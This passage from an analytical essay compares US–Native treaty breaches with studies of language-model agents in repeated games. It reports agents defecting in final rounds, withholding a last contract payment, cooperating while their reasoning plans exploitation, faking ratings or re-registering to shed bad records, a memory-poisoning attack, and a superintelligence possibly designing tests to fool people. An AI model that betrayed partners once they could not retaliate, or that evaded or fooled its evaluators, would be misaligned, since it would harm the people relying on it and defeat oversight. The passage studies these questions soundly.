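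The clearest case is the attack at Sand Creek, Colorado. In November 1864, militia attacked a Cheyenne and Arapaho village there, where the people had camped under an American flag after officials assured them they would be safe. War spread across the Plains. A federal peace commission that included General William Sherman reported in 1868 that this war had cost the government $30 million. The war was the kind of third-party punishment described earlier as a condition for keeping a promise, and it was expensive. It did not protect the nations for long, because soldiers and taxpayers bore most of the burden while settlers got the land.

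### Old promises in American courts

By 1900 no Native nation could threaten war, and enforcement of its treaties depended on American courts and Congress. In 1867 the government had promised the Kiowa and Comanche that it would take no more of their reservation without the signatures of three quarters of their adult men. In 1900 Congress opened the reservation to settlers without enough valid signatures, and Lone Wolf, a Kiowa leader, sued. In *Lone Wolf v. Hitchcock* (1903) the Supreme Court held that Congress could override a treaty by passing a later law. The Court also presumed that Congress had acted in good faith and declined to examine Lone Wolf's claim of fraud.

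An 1868 treaty reserved a large territory for the Sioux, including the Black Hills, and required the signatures of three-quarters of the adult men before any of it could be ceded. After an army expedition found gold in the hills in 1874, Congress refused to feed the Sioux, who by then depended on government rations, until they gave up the hills. Only about a tenth of the adult men signed, and Congress took the land in 1877. The Sioux needed an act of Congress before they could sue, and another to reopen the case after they lost. In *United States v. Sioux Nation* (1980), the Supreme Court ruled that the government owed them compensation.

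The award was $17.1 million, the value of the land in 1877, plus simple interest at 5% a year, for a total of about $105 million. Compound interest at the same rate would have brought the total to about $2.6 billion. The Sioux refused the money because they wanted the land, which the Court had not offered them.

In *McGirt v. Oklahoma* (2020), the Supreme Court held by five votes to four that the Creek reservation still existed for the purposes of federal criminal law, so Oklahoma had no power to try Jimcy McGirt, a Seminole citizen, for a crime committed there. In the 1830s the government had promised the Creek a permanent home in the West in exchange for their land in the East. Congress later divided the reservation into private plots and made Oklahoma a state, but it never passed a law ending the reservation. Oklahoma's courts soon applied the same reasoning to the Cherokee and several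 other nations, whose reservations together cover much of the eastern half of the state.

Two years later, after one justice was replaced, the Court narrowed the result. In *Oklahoma v. Castro-Huerta* (2022) it held, again by five to four, that a state can prosecute non-Indians for crimes against Indians on a reservation. *Worcester* had treated Indian country as outside the reach of state law, and the dissenters accused the majority of abandoning that principle.

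### Why some promises survived

The United States kept some treaty promises because they required it to give up little. Under a treaty of 1794, it still sends the Haudenosaunee cloth every year. In the same treaty, it promised never to disturb the Seneca, a Haudenosaunee nation, on their land, but in the 1960s it built a dam that flooded about 10,000 acres of that land. In Michigan, where the land and climate attracted fewer farmers than Georgia's did, only 651 of roughly 8,000 Native people moved west. The *McGirt* decision changed who could prosecute crimes but did not take anyone's farm or house.

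Cost does not explain everything. In 1974 a federal judge ruled that treaties from the 1850s entitled nations in western Washington to up to half of the harvestable salmon, which left less for commercial fishermen, and the Supreme Court largely upheld him. The nations had no more military power than in 1903, but their members had been American citizens since 1924, could vote and hire lawyers, and had allies among other citizens. Congress had also created a commission in 1946 to hear the nations' old claims.

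The courts helped by making a breach harder to hide. *Indian Canon Originalism* traces to 1832 the rule that judges read unclear treaty terms in favor of the nations. Judges now also require clear evidence that Congress meant to end a treaty right. Congress can still break any of these promises, as *Lone Wolf* allows, but it has to do so openly. In *McGirt*, the Court held that the reservation still existed because Congress had eroded it without ever voting to abolish it. This protection comes from the dominant party's own laws and voters, and owes little to fear that foreign governments or other Native nations will stop dealing with it.

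### Two readings of the history

Two recent arguments about whether powerful AI systems would keep their word to humans draw opposite lessons from these treaties. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares expect that such systems would not. In *AIs Won't Keep Their Promises*, an online supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, they cite the removals as evidence that humans often fail to act honorably toward much weaker parties. In their view, the Europeans were on the last round of the game, since the people they betrayed could no longer retaliate and they had no spotless reputation to lose. They add that in some other cases a European faction mostly kept the deal, and that some of those tribes still exist.

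In *The case for AI property rights*, Guive Assadi argues that AIs would have reason to respect human property, and that removing the Native American nations from their land was not clearly in the Americans' interest. Jefferson had wanted the nations to take up intensive farming so that they would need less land and could sell the rest without harm. In Assadi's account, this policy was working for the Cherokee until Jackson abandoned it, out of racist ideology and because the government could not keep settlers off their land. Other nations then found American offers harder to believe, and the Indian wars grew worse.

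Yudkowsky and Soares have the better account of the 1830s, but "last round" is the wrong description. The government still had decades of treaties to negotiate, and a buyer expecting to make many more purchases would ordinarily worry about its reputation. The government could break its word because the other nations could not realistically stop dealing with it. The later court victories also show that a promise can regain force when the gap in power is widest, though not through the weaker party's leverage.

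Assadi is right that bad faith could be expensive, as the war after Sand Creek was. He is less persuasive in treating removal as a break with a workable policy. Treaty terms had already become harsher in the 1820s, before Jackson took office in 1829. Jefferson had made the promise to Georgia in 1802, and in a private letter the next year he welcomed the prospect of Indian leaders falling into debt at government trading posts, because they would then sell land to pay it off. Even if removal cost the country more than it gained, the Georgians who received Cherokee farms did not pay for the wars in Florida or on the Plains.

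## Experiments with language-model agents in repeated games

A language-model agent is an AI system that uses a language model to take actions over many steps toward a goal. Businesses already use such agents to write software and deal with customers, and researchers have begun to test them in the repeated games that economists use to study promises. These games are tiny compared with an oil concession or a treaty, but they let a researcher change one condition, such as whether the partners will meet again, and keep everything else the same.

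*CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared several ways of getting agents to cooperate. It tested six models from 2024 and 2025: Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2, GPT-4o, Qwen3-30B, and two versions of Gemini 3 Flash, one of which reasoned before answering. The prompt instructed each model to maximize its own points. The results can therefore show whether an agent with a selfish goal recognizes that cooperation benefits it, but not what goals these models would pursue without that instruction.

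One of the four games the models played was the prisoner's dilemma, in which two players who cooperate earn 2 each, two who defect earn 1 each, and a lone defector earns 3 while its partner earns 0. Another was the traveler's dilemma, in which two sellers each name a price from $2 to $5, and the one that undercuts the other gains at its expense. In a third, the public goods game, three players decide whether to pay into a pot that grows by half before they share it equally.

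The trust game comes closest to hold-up. An investor decides whether to put another $4 into a partner's business, which quadruples the money, and the partner decides whether to share the proceeds. If the investor invests and the partner shares, each earns 10. If the partner instead keeps everything, it earns 20 and the investor earns nothing. But the partner has to choose before it learns whether the investor has paid, unlike a government that already has the mine.

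When the models played each game only once, they nearly always defected, whether or not they reasoned first. The exception was GPT-4o, the oldest of the six, which cooperated about half the time outside the public goods game.

### The same partner or a new one

Tewolde and colleagues then changed the rules in four ways. Under "repetition," the same players kept meeting, with an 80% chance of another round after each one, and saw what everyone had done in the last three rounds. Under "reputation," each player met new partners every round and saw what those partners had done in their last three rounds. A fuller version also showed how the people those partners had played against had behaved. "Mediation" let players hand their decision to a third party whose plan everyone could read beforehand, and "contracts" let them agree on binding payments. The agents proposed the mediators and contracts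 themselves and voted on them.

An 80% chance of another round corresponds to a discount factor δ of 0.8. By the earlier condition for keeping a promise, cooperation requires a δ of at least 0.5 in the prisoner's dilemma and at least 0.625 for the partner in the trust game. The short memory doesn't remove the incentive to cooperate. A defector in the prisoner's dilemma gains 1 immediately, but if its partner then stops cooperating, it loses at least 1.95 after discounting over the next three rounds.

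The table gives the average payoff on a scale where 0 means everyone defects and 1 means everyone cooperates. The figures for single games are converted from the payoffs that Tewolde and colleagues report. They ran each combination of models only three times, so small differences mean little.

| Rules | Prisoner's dilemma | Trust game | Traveler's dilemma | Public goods | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
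| Single play | 0.10 | 0.09 | 0.06 | 0.03 | 0.07 |
| Repetition | 0.77 | 0.89 | 0.36 | 0.33 | 0.59 |
| Reputation | 0.41 | 0.67 | 0.04 | 0.17 | 0.32 |
| Reputation, fuller record | 0.36 | 0.43 | 0.02 | 0.10 | 0.23 |
| Mediation | 0.83 | 0.81 | 0.67 | 0.47 | 0.70 |
| Contracts | 0.84 | 0.78 | 0.71 | 0.88 | 0.80 |

Repetition supported cooperation well in the trust game, where the investor can stop investing if its partner cheats. It worked much less well in the traveler's dilemma and the public goods game. GPT-5.2, GPT-4o and Qwen3-30B often defected in the first round of those two games, although they had been told they would probably meet the same players again. Punishment is also harder to target among three players, because a player who stops contributing hurts the honest player as well as the cheat.

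Reputation encouraged cooperation much less than repetition did in every game. In the laboratory hold-up experiment described earlier, people also paid fairly more often when the victim could retaliate than when strangers could see their record. The agents did punish bad records, defecting 80% to 100% of the time against a partner that had defected in the previous round. But they also cooperated less with a partner that had just cooperated than with one that had no history.

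A good reputation is supposed to have the opposite effect, but the comparison has a flaw. Players lack a history only in the first round, so the comparison is also between the first round and all later ones, and cooperation may have declined over time for other reasons. Tewolde and colleagues suggest that a few defectors can spoil everyone's dealings when partners keep changing. Whatever the cause, an agent has less to lose by defecting when a clean record brings it less benefit.

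Average payoffs were lower with the fuller record, perhaps because the models handled long histories badly. That record should have helped, because it lets a player distinguish a cheat from someone who defected only to punish a cheat. Without that distinction, third parties who punish cheats would lose their own good reputations.

In further runs of the prisoner's dilemma, reputation also worked better when the chance of another round was lower. That is hard to reconcile with agents protecting their reputations for the sake of future business, since they had less future business to expect. Repetition worked about equally well whether that chance was 70%, 80% or 90%. That is consistent with the theory, because all three values are well above the 50% needed to sustain cooperation in this game. A better test would include values below 50%, where cooperation should collapse.

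Mediation and contracts did best, but both rely on an outside enforcer. The mediator carries out its announced plan, and the payments agreed in a contract happen automatically. How much better the two did than repetition roughly measures what a reliable court would add. The gap was largest in the two games where repetition did worst.

### What happens when successful models spread

Users might drop agents that earn little and switch to better ones. To model this, Tewolde and colleagues started with equal shares of the six models and calculated 1,000 steps in which each model's share grew or shrank according to its payoff against the current mix, while its way of playing stayed fixed. The average score rose from 0.59 to 0.99 in repeated play but fell from 0.07 to 0.02 in single play. The researchers could not do the same calculation for reputation, because a player's payoff there depends on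 the whole sequence of partners it meets.

A simple example shows why repetition makes such a difference. Suppose some players in a population always defect, while the rest play tit-for-tat, cooperating in the first round and then copying their partner's previous move. With an 80% chance of another round, their average payoffs per round in the prisoner's dilemma are as follows.

| | Against tit-for-tat | Against a constant defector | In an evenly mixed population |
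|---|---|---|---|
| Tit-for-tat | 2.0 | 0.8 | 1.4 |
| Constant defector | 1.4 | 1.0 | 1.2 |

The defector beats its partner in any single match, but it earns less overall because it never gets the 2 a round that two cooperators earn together. As tit-for-tat spreads, its players meet one another more often, and their advantage grows. Tit-for-tat players take over the population from any starting share above 25%. When the game is played only once, defection spreads because a defector earns more than a cooperator against either kind of partner.

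In the repeated traveler's dilemma, the reasoning version of Gemini 3 Flash earned the full cooperative payoff of 5.00 against the final population, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 earned 3.72 and Qwen3-30B earned 2.67. The average payoff rose because models that succeeded in cooperating replaced the others.

This is encouraging for markets in which many similar agents deal with one another, but less so for hold-up. The process spreads whichever models earn the most points, and defectors earn less only because their partners can punish them later. If one side could take a large gain from a partner with nothing left to withhold, the same process would spread the models that took it.

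### When the models know which round is last

The agents in the repeated games above never knew which round would be the last. In *Reputation, Strategy, and Emotion Effects on Generative AI Cooperation*, de Melo, Feng and colleagues (2026) had models play a prisoner's dilemma of exactly 20 rounds. Each player earned 5 points for mutual cooperation and 3 for mutual defection, while a lone defector earned 7 and its partner 2.

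The partners followed scripts. A "generous" partner always rewarded cooperation and often forgave defection, while an "extortionist" partner exploited the model, cooperating just often enough to keep it cooperating. Before play, the researchers told the model either that its partner's questionnaire answers showed the partner to be cooperative or competitive, or that they knew nothing about the partner. After each round, the model also saw a picture of the partner's face, with an expression that suggested cooperative intentions, competitive intentions, or neither.

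The researchers ran Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 3 and GPT-5.2, all of which reason before answering, ten times under each of the 18 combinations of partner strategy, stated reputation and facial expression. The models cooperated in 91% of rounds with generous partners and 18% with extortionist ones. Stated reputation mattered less: they cooperated in 62% of rounds with partners described as cooperative and 42% with those described as competitive. Facial expressions had no overall effect. An earlier generation of models without built-in reasoning (Claude 3.5, Gemini 2.0 Flash and GPT-4o) had responded to all three cues.

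The older models also seem to have been worse at interpreting the game. In a control game where cooperation is always the better choice, they cooperated about 60% of the time, compared with 100% for the newer models. Some of their apparent reciprocity may therefore have been imitation of the partner.

These results show how agents respond to someone else's reputation, but they don't show whether an agent would protect its own, because the scripted partners knew nothing about the model except what it had done in that game. The hold-up problem depends on whether a dominant party cares about its own reputation, so the last round, when a defector has nothing more to lose, provides more useful evidence.

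In the last round, the models generally defected against extortionist partners but differed widely in how they treated generous ones. With generous partners, GPT-5.2 always defected, which is the best reply to a partner that cannot punish it afterward. The government in the earlier mining example acts similarly when it keeps its promise for decades and then seizes the mine in the final year. Claude Sonnet 4.6 always cooperated, even though defecting against a partner that cooperated would have earned it 7 points instead of 5. Gemini 3 always cooperated when told that the partner was cooperative, but not always when told the opposite.

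This may reassure a person dealing with Claude Sonnet 4.6, though the amount at stake was 2 points in a game. De Melo and colleagues draw the more practical lesson that someone who knows which model is behind an agent can use the differences between models to time a betrayal.

### Breaking a catering contract

In *Evaluating Rational Contracting in Natural Language*, Sajja, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026) tested newer models (Claude Opus 5, Gemini 3.6 Flash and GPT-5.6 Sol) in a simulated catering business. A contract runs for eleven weeks. The customer pays in odd weeks, and the caterer buys ingredients and delivers pizza, pasta and soup in even weeks. In some versions, ingredient prices vary, food spoils and part of an order fails to arrive. The two sides cannot talk or renegotiate once the contract starts, and no court enforces it.

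Each agent was prompted to maximize its profit or, if it was the customer, the value it got from the deal. It worked through 180 prepared contracts with a scripted partner that honored the contract until the agent broke it, then stopped dealing with the agent. Depending on the model and its role, agents broke the contract unprovoked in 16% to 90% of games.

The 90% figure is for GPT-5.6 Sol as the customer, which typically withheld the last payment once the caterer had delivered everything. If it had missed a payment earlier, it would have lost the remaining meals. It met its obligations in 83% of the weeks before any breach by the caterer. With this approach, it ended with an average of $366 in money and meals, compared with $344 for a scripted customer that honored the contract.

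The caterers had less to gain from breaking the contract, because a payment was still due after their last delivery. Claude Opus 5 broke it in 42% of games as the caterer, GPT-5.6 Sol in 29% and Gemini 3.6 Flash in 16%. A caterer scripted to try to comply failed to do so in only 3%. In one game, Claude Opus 5 delivered as agreed until the remaining payments no longer covered the cost of its ingredients, then stopped. This is a very small-scale example of the obsolescing bargain, in which the customer loses leverage as the payments it still owes run down.

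Difficult contracts don't fully explain the breaches. In the versions with unpredictable supplies, agents broke contracts about equally often whether a careful caterer could fulfill them 95% of the time or only 55%. A preliminary analysis of the agents' written reasoning, done with the help of a language model, classed 94% of the customers' breaches as deliberate but only 56% of the caterers', some of whom had apparently just planned badly.

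Sajja and colleagues then added a sentence to the prompt, telling the agent that it was in a repeated game and might lose future contracts with the same partner if it breached. Breaches became much rarer. A direct instruction to avoid breaking the contract also reduced breaches. With prompts of these kinds, the breach rate was between 2.8% and 13.1%.

The effect of the first sentence fits the theory of relational contracts, and it appeared in newer models than those in the four-game comparison. But no further contracts were at stake, and the agent may have read the sentence as a hint that it should comply. An experiment could test this by varying how much the future contracts are worth. An agent weighing future profits should break its word more often when the contracts are worth less, while one following a hint should not.

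The agents playing caterers lost profit by being honest. When the prompt combined the warning about future contracts with the instruction to comply, they stopped cheating but still did not run the business well, and their profits fell well below those of the scripted caterer that tried to comply.

In a separate test, the agents negotiated contracts with one another and reached agreement in 159 of 162 attempts. They could have protected themselves with clauses that reduced the next payment after a short delivery or ended the deal after a breach, but they added such clauses only when the prompt encouraged it. About 15% of the time, an agent accepted a deal even though it could expect to do better with no deal.

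Good behavior in such tests is also hard to interpret. In *M3-BENCH*, Xie, Shi and colleagues (2026) had 11 models and 50 people play 24 games, and scored the players' actions, stated reasons and messages separately. Some models cooperated while their written reasoning was about finding opportunities to exploit the other side. People's actions, reasons and messages were much more consistent with one another than the models' were, though the best models did better in the games.

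A self-enforcing agreement can work with an opportunist as long as the opportunist benefits from honesty. The opportunist becomes dangerous when the balance of power shifts, and its earlier record can't be used to predict this. A model's written reasoning might help, but it may not reflect how the model reached its decision. Claude Opus 4.5, which scored the reasoning, was also one of the 11 language models compared.

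### When one side can manage alone

*Commitment To Cooperation With Self-Negotiated Contracts* (Wyse, Bustos et al., 2026) studies a game in which one player can be much stronger than the other. Two players, Red and Blue, cross a board of red, blue and neutral squares, giving up a chip of the matching color for each square they enter. Red starts with red chips and Blue with blue chips, and each also has two green chips for the neutral squares. Reaching the goal earns 20 points, and each unused chip is worth 5.

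A player can promise to use its own chips for some of the other's later moves in return for the same favor. Nothing enforces the promise, and a player who keeps it loses 5 points per chip. On 40 of the 80 boards, Red can reach the goal alone, but Blue needs at least one of Red's chips to finish. Red's position on these boards resembles that of a government whose own oil company could run the field.

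Six models from 2025 each played against a copy of themselves. Across all 80 boards, players failed to make 32% of promised payments on average, either by choice or because they had run out of chips. The failure rate ranged from 1% for Claude Haiku 4.5 to 94% for Qwen3-30B. On the boards where Red was stronger, no model found a deal that left both players better off than if they had not dealt at all.

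Enforced contracts mainly helped Blue, the weaker player. When the players could agree beforehand which squares each would pay for, and a program carried out the agreement, Blue's average score on these boards rose by 68%, while Red's did not change significantly. About half of these contracts assigned each player the same number of squares, so Red often failed to use its advantage.

Red did better when the two players bargained over points instead of squares. When Red made a take-it-or-leave-it offer, the resulting contracts gave it on average 7.4 points more than it promised in return. But this is a hard opening bargain, like a low price in a nation's first land treaty, rather than hold-up.

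Red's advantage is also fixed from the start, and each game is played only once, so neither player has a reputation to protect. The catering contract is closer to a shift in power, because each side has less left to offer every week, but both sides know from the beginning when it will end. None of the experiments by Tewolde and colleagues, de Melo and colleagues, Sajja and colleagues or Wyse and colleagues lets one side become dominant during open-ended dealings.

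A simple repeated game could test whether an agent keeps its promises because of the value of future dealings. Suppose the agent gains 1 point by breaking a promise, and there is an 80% chance of another round after each round. In theory, it will keep its word only if cooperation earns it at least 0.25 points more in each later round than it would get after a breach. A researcher could set this benefit at 0.5 in some games and 0.2 in others. An agent that kept the promise at 0.5 and broke it at 0.2 would fit the theory. One that still kept it at 0.2 would have some other reason for doing so, which a weaker party would want to understand.

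These four studies also do not show whether agents treat people differently from other AIs. Tewolde and colleagues paired models with models, and Wyse and colleagues paired each model with a copy of itself. The other two teams used scripted partners, and neither compared a partner described as human with one described as an AI. In the 20-round game, the partner appeared as a virtual face with a name such as "Anonymous5162."

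## Reputation records for AI agents whose identity can change

In the reputation experiments, no agent could escape its record, because the researchers kept track of every player. An agent that sells services on the open internet may be able to escape a bad record by returning under a new name. Its owner can also keep the name and replace the AI model behind it.

*ERC-8004* (De Rossi, Crapis and Ellis, 2025) proposed public registries to help agents from different organizations find one another and decide which to trust. The registries run on blockchains, which are shared ledgers that no single company controls, and anyone can register an agent. An identity registry gives each agent a number and points to a file describing its services. A reputation registry collects ratings from customers, who may be people or other agents. A validation registry would hold independent checks of an agent's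 work.

The identity and reputation registries went live on the Ethereum blockchain in January 2026. Xiong, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?*, counted 173,473 registered agents on three blockchains by mid-May. Only 3% to 15% of them, depending on the blockchain, had a valid description that listed at least one service.

A customer with no other information tends to choose an agent with good ratings and trust it with larger jobs. But the owner of a badly rated agent can register it again with an empty record, or fake a good one. The 2025 draft accepted ratings only from customers the agent had authorized when it took the job. The current version accepts them from anyone except the agent's owner or operators, but an owner can evade this rule by opening another account. Posting a rating typically costs 5.5 cents on Ethereum and less than half a cent on the other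 two blockchains.

Xiong and colleagues found that more than 98% of ratings came with no proof of payment and no link to a task. Between 59% and 91% of reviewers had received their first funds from the same source as other reviewers. A shared source doesn't prove that one person controls the accounts, but many of these groups also gave near-identical ratings to one agent after another. Without their ratings, 16% of the rated agents on Ethereum would have no ratings left, as would 78% and 87% of those on the other two blockchains. A single rating can also ruin an honest agent's average, because the registry sets no practical limit on the size of a rating. The most-rated agent averaged 99.9 over 1,552 ratings, and another rating of about −155,000 would bring its average to zero.

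These figures describe a young market with little money in it. On Base, one of the three blockchains, the median agent had received 70 cents, counting only agents whose payments Xiong and colleagues could trace. De Rossi and colleagues also expected separate services to filter the ratings and calculate scores. Xiong and colleagues recommend tying each rating to a real transaction, which would make records more expensive to fake but would not stop an agent from abandoning a bad record.

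### What it costs to start again

Economists studied this problem before AI agents existed. In *The Social Cost of Cheap Pseudonyms* (2001), Eric Friedman and Paul Resnick considered markets where anyone can take a new name for free. Nobody can then tell a newcomer from a cheat who has just changed names. To deter cheating, established traders have to treat every newcomer badly for a while, including the honest ones. Friedman and Resnick showed that no equilibrium does substantially better than one with these "dues" for newcomers. A market can avoid the waste by charging for names, or by having a trusted authority issue each trader a single name that the trader cannot replace.

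Gatta, Naviglio and Tarantelli (2026), in *Tempting the Agent*, model the choice facing an agent that can abandon its record and start again. The agent's reputation has a level, roughly its average rating, and a maturity, the amount of evidence behind that rating. An agent that averages 95 over three thousand jobs attracts more business than one that averages 95 over three jobs. In each period, the agent can serve its customers honestly for a fee or take part of the money they have entrusted to it. If it takes the money, it either continues with a damaged record or starts again with almost none.

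Suppose a breach gains the agent 40, a good name earns it 5 a period more than a new name would, and its discount factor δ is 0.95. If it can rebuild its name in three periods, the breach costs it

5 × (0.95 + 0.95² + 0.95³) ≈ 14,

so cheating pays. If rebuilding takes twenty periods, the loss is about 61 and the agent does better by staying honest. The balance tips at eleven periods, when the loss is about 41. An agent that can rebuild in three periods can also cheat again each time it has a good name. It then averages 11.25 a period more than a new name would earn, compared with 5 for an honest agent.

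Customers can protect themselves by limiting what they entrust to the agent. If the agent could gain only 13 from a breach, even a three-period setback would deter it. Oil companies that start with a small investment rely on the same logic. But as *AgentValve* (2026) points out, a reputation score does not set such a limit, and an automated buyer that relies on the score alone could put any amount at risk.

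A better reputation doesn't always make an agent more trustworthy, because it brings in more money to steal as well as more future fees. Suppose an agent earns a fee of 6% each period on the money it handles and could steal 70% of that money. If its reputation changes very slowly, an extra dollar of business each period is worth $1.20 in present and future fees when the discount factor δ is 0.95, which is more than the 70 cents it could steal. When δ is 0.9, the fees are worth only 60 cents, so each improvement in reputation makes theft more tempting.

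Gatta and colleagues find that cheating is generally less attractive when a breach forces an agent to start again with a new identity than when it can keep its old one. In an open registry, however, the agent can choose whichever option leaves it better off. *Trustless Agents Plus*, a proposal for linking an agent's registrations, would keep penalties attached to an agent's main identity even after it dropped the registration it misbehaved under. This would make the old identity less valuable, but it would not by itself stop the owner from creating a new one.

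A deposit that the agent forfeits if it cheats can make up for a short rebuilding time. In the example with three periods, a deposit of 27 is enough, because the agent gains only 13 from a breach and loses about 14 in later business. If tying up the deposit costs the agent 5% of the deposit each period, and the agent need not post one while rebuilding, a good reputation is worth less and the deposit has to be about 31. Gatta and colleagues also find that larger deposits lead honest agents to put less effort into their work, because the extra business that good ratings bring is less profitable.

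A deposit also requires a person or program to decide whether the agent cheated and, if so, to take the money. Judging this may be easy when an agent fails to deliver a file, but not when it delivers bad advice. With a deposit, the customer relies on an outside enforcer as well as on the agent's wish to keep its name.

### Can a record describe an agent that keeps changing?

Hu, Rong and Van Kleek (2026), in *Dissociative Identity*, argue that reputation cannot work for language-model agents, even if new names are expensive. They identify eight conditions that a reputation system needs and four features of these agents that undermine those conditions. An agent's owner can change its model, instructions or tools without changing its name. A new prompt can make the same model behave very differently. Someone can erase or edit the agent's memory. And copying an agent costs almost nothing.

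The last column of the table suggests how an owner or a market could address each problem.

| Condition | Features that undermine it | Possible remedy |
|---|---|---|
| The same party persists | Replaceable parts, cheap copying | Disclose changes of model or instructions |
| Past behavior predicts future behavior | Replaceable parts, switchable persona | Test updates before using them |
| The same parties meet repeatedly | Replaceable parts, switchable persona | Keep the setup fixed during a contract |
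| The party and others remember | Detachable memory, cheap copying | Show the agent its record before each job |
| Others can observe behavior | Replaceable parts, switchable persona | Sell services whose results customers can check |
| A bad reputation is costly to the party | Detachable memory, cheap copying | Make the agent or its owner lose income |
| A new identity is costly | Replaceable parts, cheap copying | Require a deposit or a verified owner |
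| Others learn from a punishment | Detachable memory, cheap copying | Publish breaches where owners and developers will see them |

For a bad reputation to influence a party in a repeated game, the expected loss only has to change what that party does. Hu and colleagues set a stricter condition than necessary when they argue that exclusion has to hurt, citing research in which social exclusion activated a brain region involved in physical pain. The party doesn't have to feel anything, and the chain store in Selten's game does not. In the catering experiment, merely mentioning future contracts made breaches much rarer.

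The objection about memory has a similar weakness, because deterrence can work even if an agent forgets past punishments, as long as it knows before each decision what it would lose by a breach. Hu and colleagues imagine telling an agent that someone has punished it for misconduct. The agent may sound sorry, but the lesson disappears when its context resets. Memory also creates a security problem. Hu and colleagues cite an attack that planted false memories in agents with 98.2% success, using only ordinary queries. An attacker who takes over a trusted agent can exploit its reputation, even if the agent itself wants to protect it.

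An agent's replaceable parts are a more serious problem. In the last round of the 20-round game, GPT-5.2 always betrayed a generous partner and Claude Sonnet 4.6 never did. An agent's owner could switch between these models and keep the same ratings. Hu and colleagues propose tying an agent's identity cryptographically to its exact setup, so that any change resets its reputation. But if fixing a small bug erased years of good ratings, a good record would be worth less and the agent would have less reason to protect it. Hu and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has settled how large a change should be to reset a reputation.

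Reputation fails in an open registry when new identities are easy to create, but a market can choose to make them harder to create. Hu and colleagues cite a 2005 proof by Alice Cheng and Eric Friedman that no useful reputation score that treats all participants alike can resist fake identities. The proof doesn't cover scores that give more weight to reviewers the customer already trusts.

Most of the remedies in the table depend on an owner who has something to lose. Hu and colleagues accept that this can work when an identifiable company runs the agent. They expect it to fail as agents hire other agents and people at the end of a long chain take the blame for decisions they could not control. Some agents may eventually have no owner. An ownerless agent could still post a deposit or value its future income, but customers would have to know a lot about its goals to rely on either.

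### Names that outlast the people behind them

A company can also replace everyone who works for it and keep its name. David Kreps's *Corporate Culture and Economic Theory* (1990) explains why customers might still trust it. Suppose each owner runs a firm for one period and then sells it. Customers trust the firm's name as long as nobody has cheated under it. The owner will never see these customers again but still treats them honestly, because nobody will pay for a ruined name.

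With the numbers used above, a name that earns an extra 5 every period is worth 100. An owner who cheats gains 40 but gives up a sale next period that is worth 95 today. But if anyone could build an equally good name in three periods, no buyer would pay more than about 14 for it, and the owner would cheat. A lasting name therefore solves the problem of changing owners only if it is hard to replace with a new one.

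Steven Tadelis (1999) showed in *What's in a Name?* that when customers can't see that a name has changed hands, good names still sell, but there is no equilibrium in which only good firms buy them. Agent registries raise the same worry, because each identity is a token that the owner can sell. In the forum discussion of *ERC-8004*, one contributor objected that a rated agent might not perform the same way after a sale. The blockchain makes a transfer of the token public, but an owner can replace the agent's model without leaving such a record.

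An AI agent's reputation could attach to an account, a model family or a developer. An account is the easiest of these to rate, but also the easiest to abandon. A model family, such as Claude or GPT, is harder to abandon, and Hu and colleagues report that most of the agents in a 2025 index relied on three families. If one agent cheated, customers might become wary of many others built on the same family. But they would have to work out whether the model or the agent owner's instructions were at fault, and the next version of the model might behave differently.

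A developer is the party most like the firm in Kreps's model, because it sells successive AI models under the same name. A scandal over one could reduce sales of the next, so the developer has a reason to make its models keep their promises, even if the models don't care about its name. It can also test a new model against promises made about an old one. The incentive is much weaker if the developer expects to go bankrupt, or to earn more from a single breach than from all its future customers.

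Hu and colleagues also describe a proposal by Yonathan Arbel, Simon Goldstein and Peter Salib for "algorithmic corporations", which people would own and AIs would run. Such a company could own property, including computing power, and others could sue it. The AIs running it would have assets to protect, so they might have reason to keep the company's goals and promises stable as the underlying models changed. But this plan relies on courts as well as reputation.

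### Can an AI make a promise for its successor?

A developer's reputation protects people only while the developer controls its models. In the supplement to *If Anyone Builds It*, Yudkowsky and Soares imagine a promise meant to outlast that control. A young AI that people can still shut down promises that if they let it grow into a superintelligence (an AI far more capable than any human), it will devote a significant share of the universe's resources to a future that people would consider wonderful.

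Yudkowsky and Soares doubt that a young AI's promises can bind the AI it becomes. Training may have taught the young AI to talk like an honorable person, and this persona may largely control what it does. They expect that control to fail as the AI becomes vastly more capable, so they regard the later AI as a different person. They note that most adults don't feel bound by promises they made at age four, though they warn against taking the comparison too far.

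An adult can usually ignore such a promise because nothing important depends on keeping it. A company with an entirely new staff still pays its old debts if it wants new credit, and successor governments have sometimes settled their predecessors' debts for the same reason. A more capable model that still needed customers, chips or legal permission from people would have a similar reason to keep an earlier model's promise. Yudkowsky and Soares describe an AI that no longer needs any of these, so its reputation with humans would give it no reason to keep the promise. It might have other reasons, such as wanting later AIs to respect its own claims.

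Even if the young AI could bind its successor, people would have trouble knowing that it had. Yudkowsky and Soares compare them to someone buying an $8,000 used car. The car is worth $10,000 if it works and nothing if it doesn't, so the buyer should want at least an 80% chance that it works. A seller's assurance doesn't help if dishonest sellers say the same thing. An honest AI would lose a deal that both sides wanted because people could not distinguish it from a dishonest one.

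Yudkowsky and Soares say the deal could work if people could examine a young AI and predict how the resulting superintelligence would make decisions. People could then release only an AI that would keep its promise, which would give AIs that might otherwise break their promises a reason to become trustworthy. Researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, where Yudkowsky and Soares work, have shown how computer programs can get this kind of assurance by reading each other's code. Their program FairBot cooperates in a prisoner's dilemma only if it can prove that the other program will cooperate with it. Two FairBots cooperate even if they play only once and have no reputation to protect. People cannot yet predict an AI's decisions in anything like this way.

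A car buyer can manage with an imperfect inspection. If 60% of the cars work, and the inspection passes all of those but only a quarter of the broken ones, about 86% of the cars that pass will work. A mistake about a superintelligence would do far more harm than losing $8,000, so a test of the AI would have to be much more reliable. People also could not safely let the AI design the test. As Yudkowsky and Soares point out, a weak AI might be wrong about what it will become, and a very capable one could design a test to fool them.

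Researchers could start with a more modest test on current models. One model could promise a partner a share of later earnings, and a newer model could then take over the account and decide whether to pay. The researchers could vary whether future partners would learn of a breach, to see whether the newer model honored the promise only to protect the account's reputation. The results would apply only to models that still need partners, not to the superintelligence that worries Yudkowsky and Soares.

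## The proposal to keep peace through repeated trade between humans and AIs

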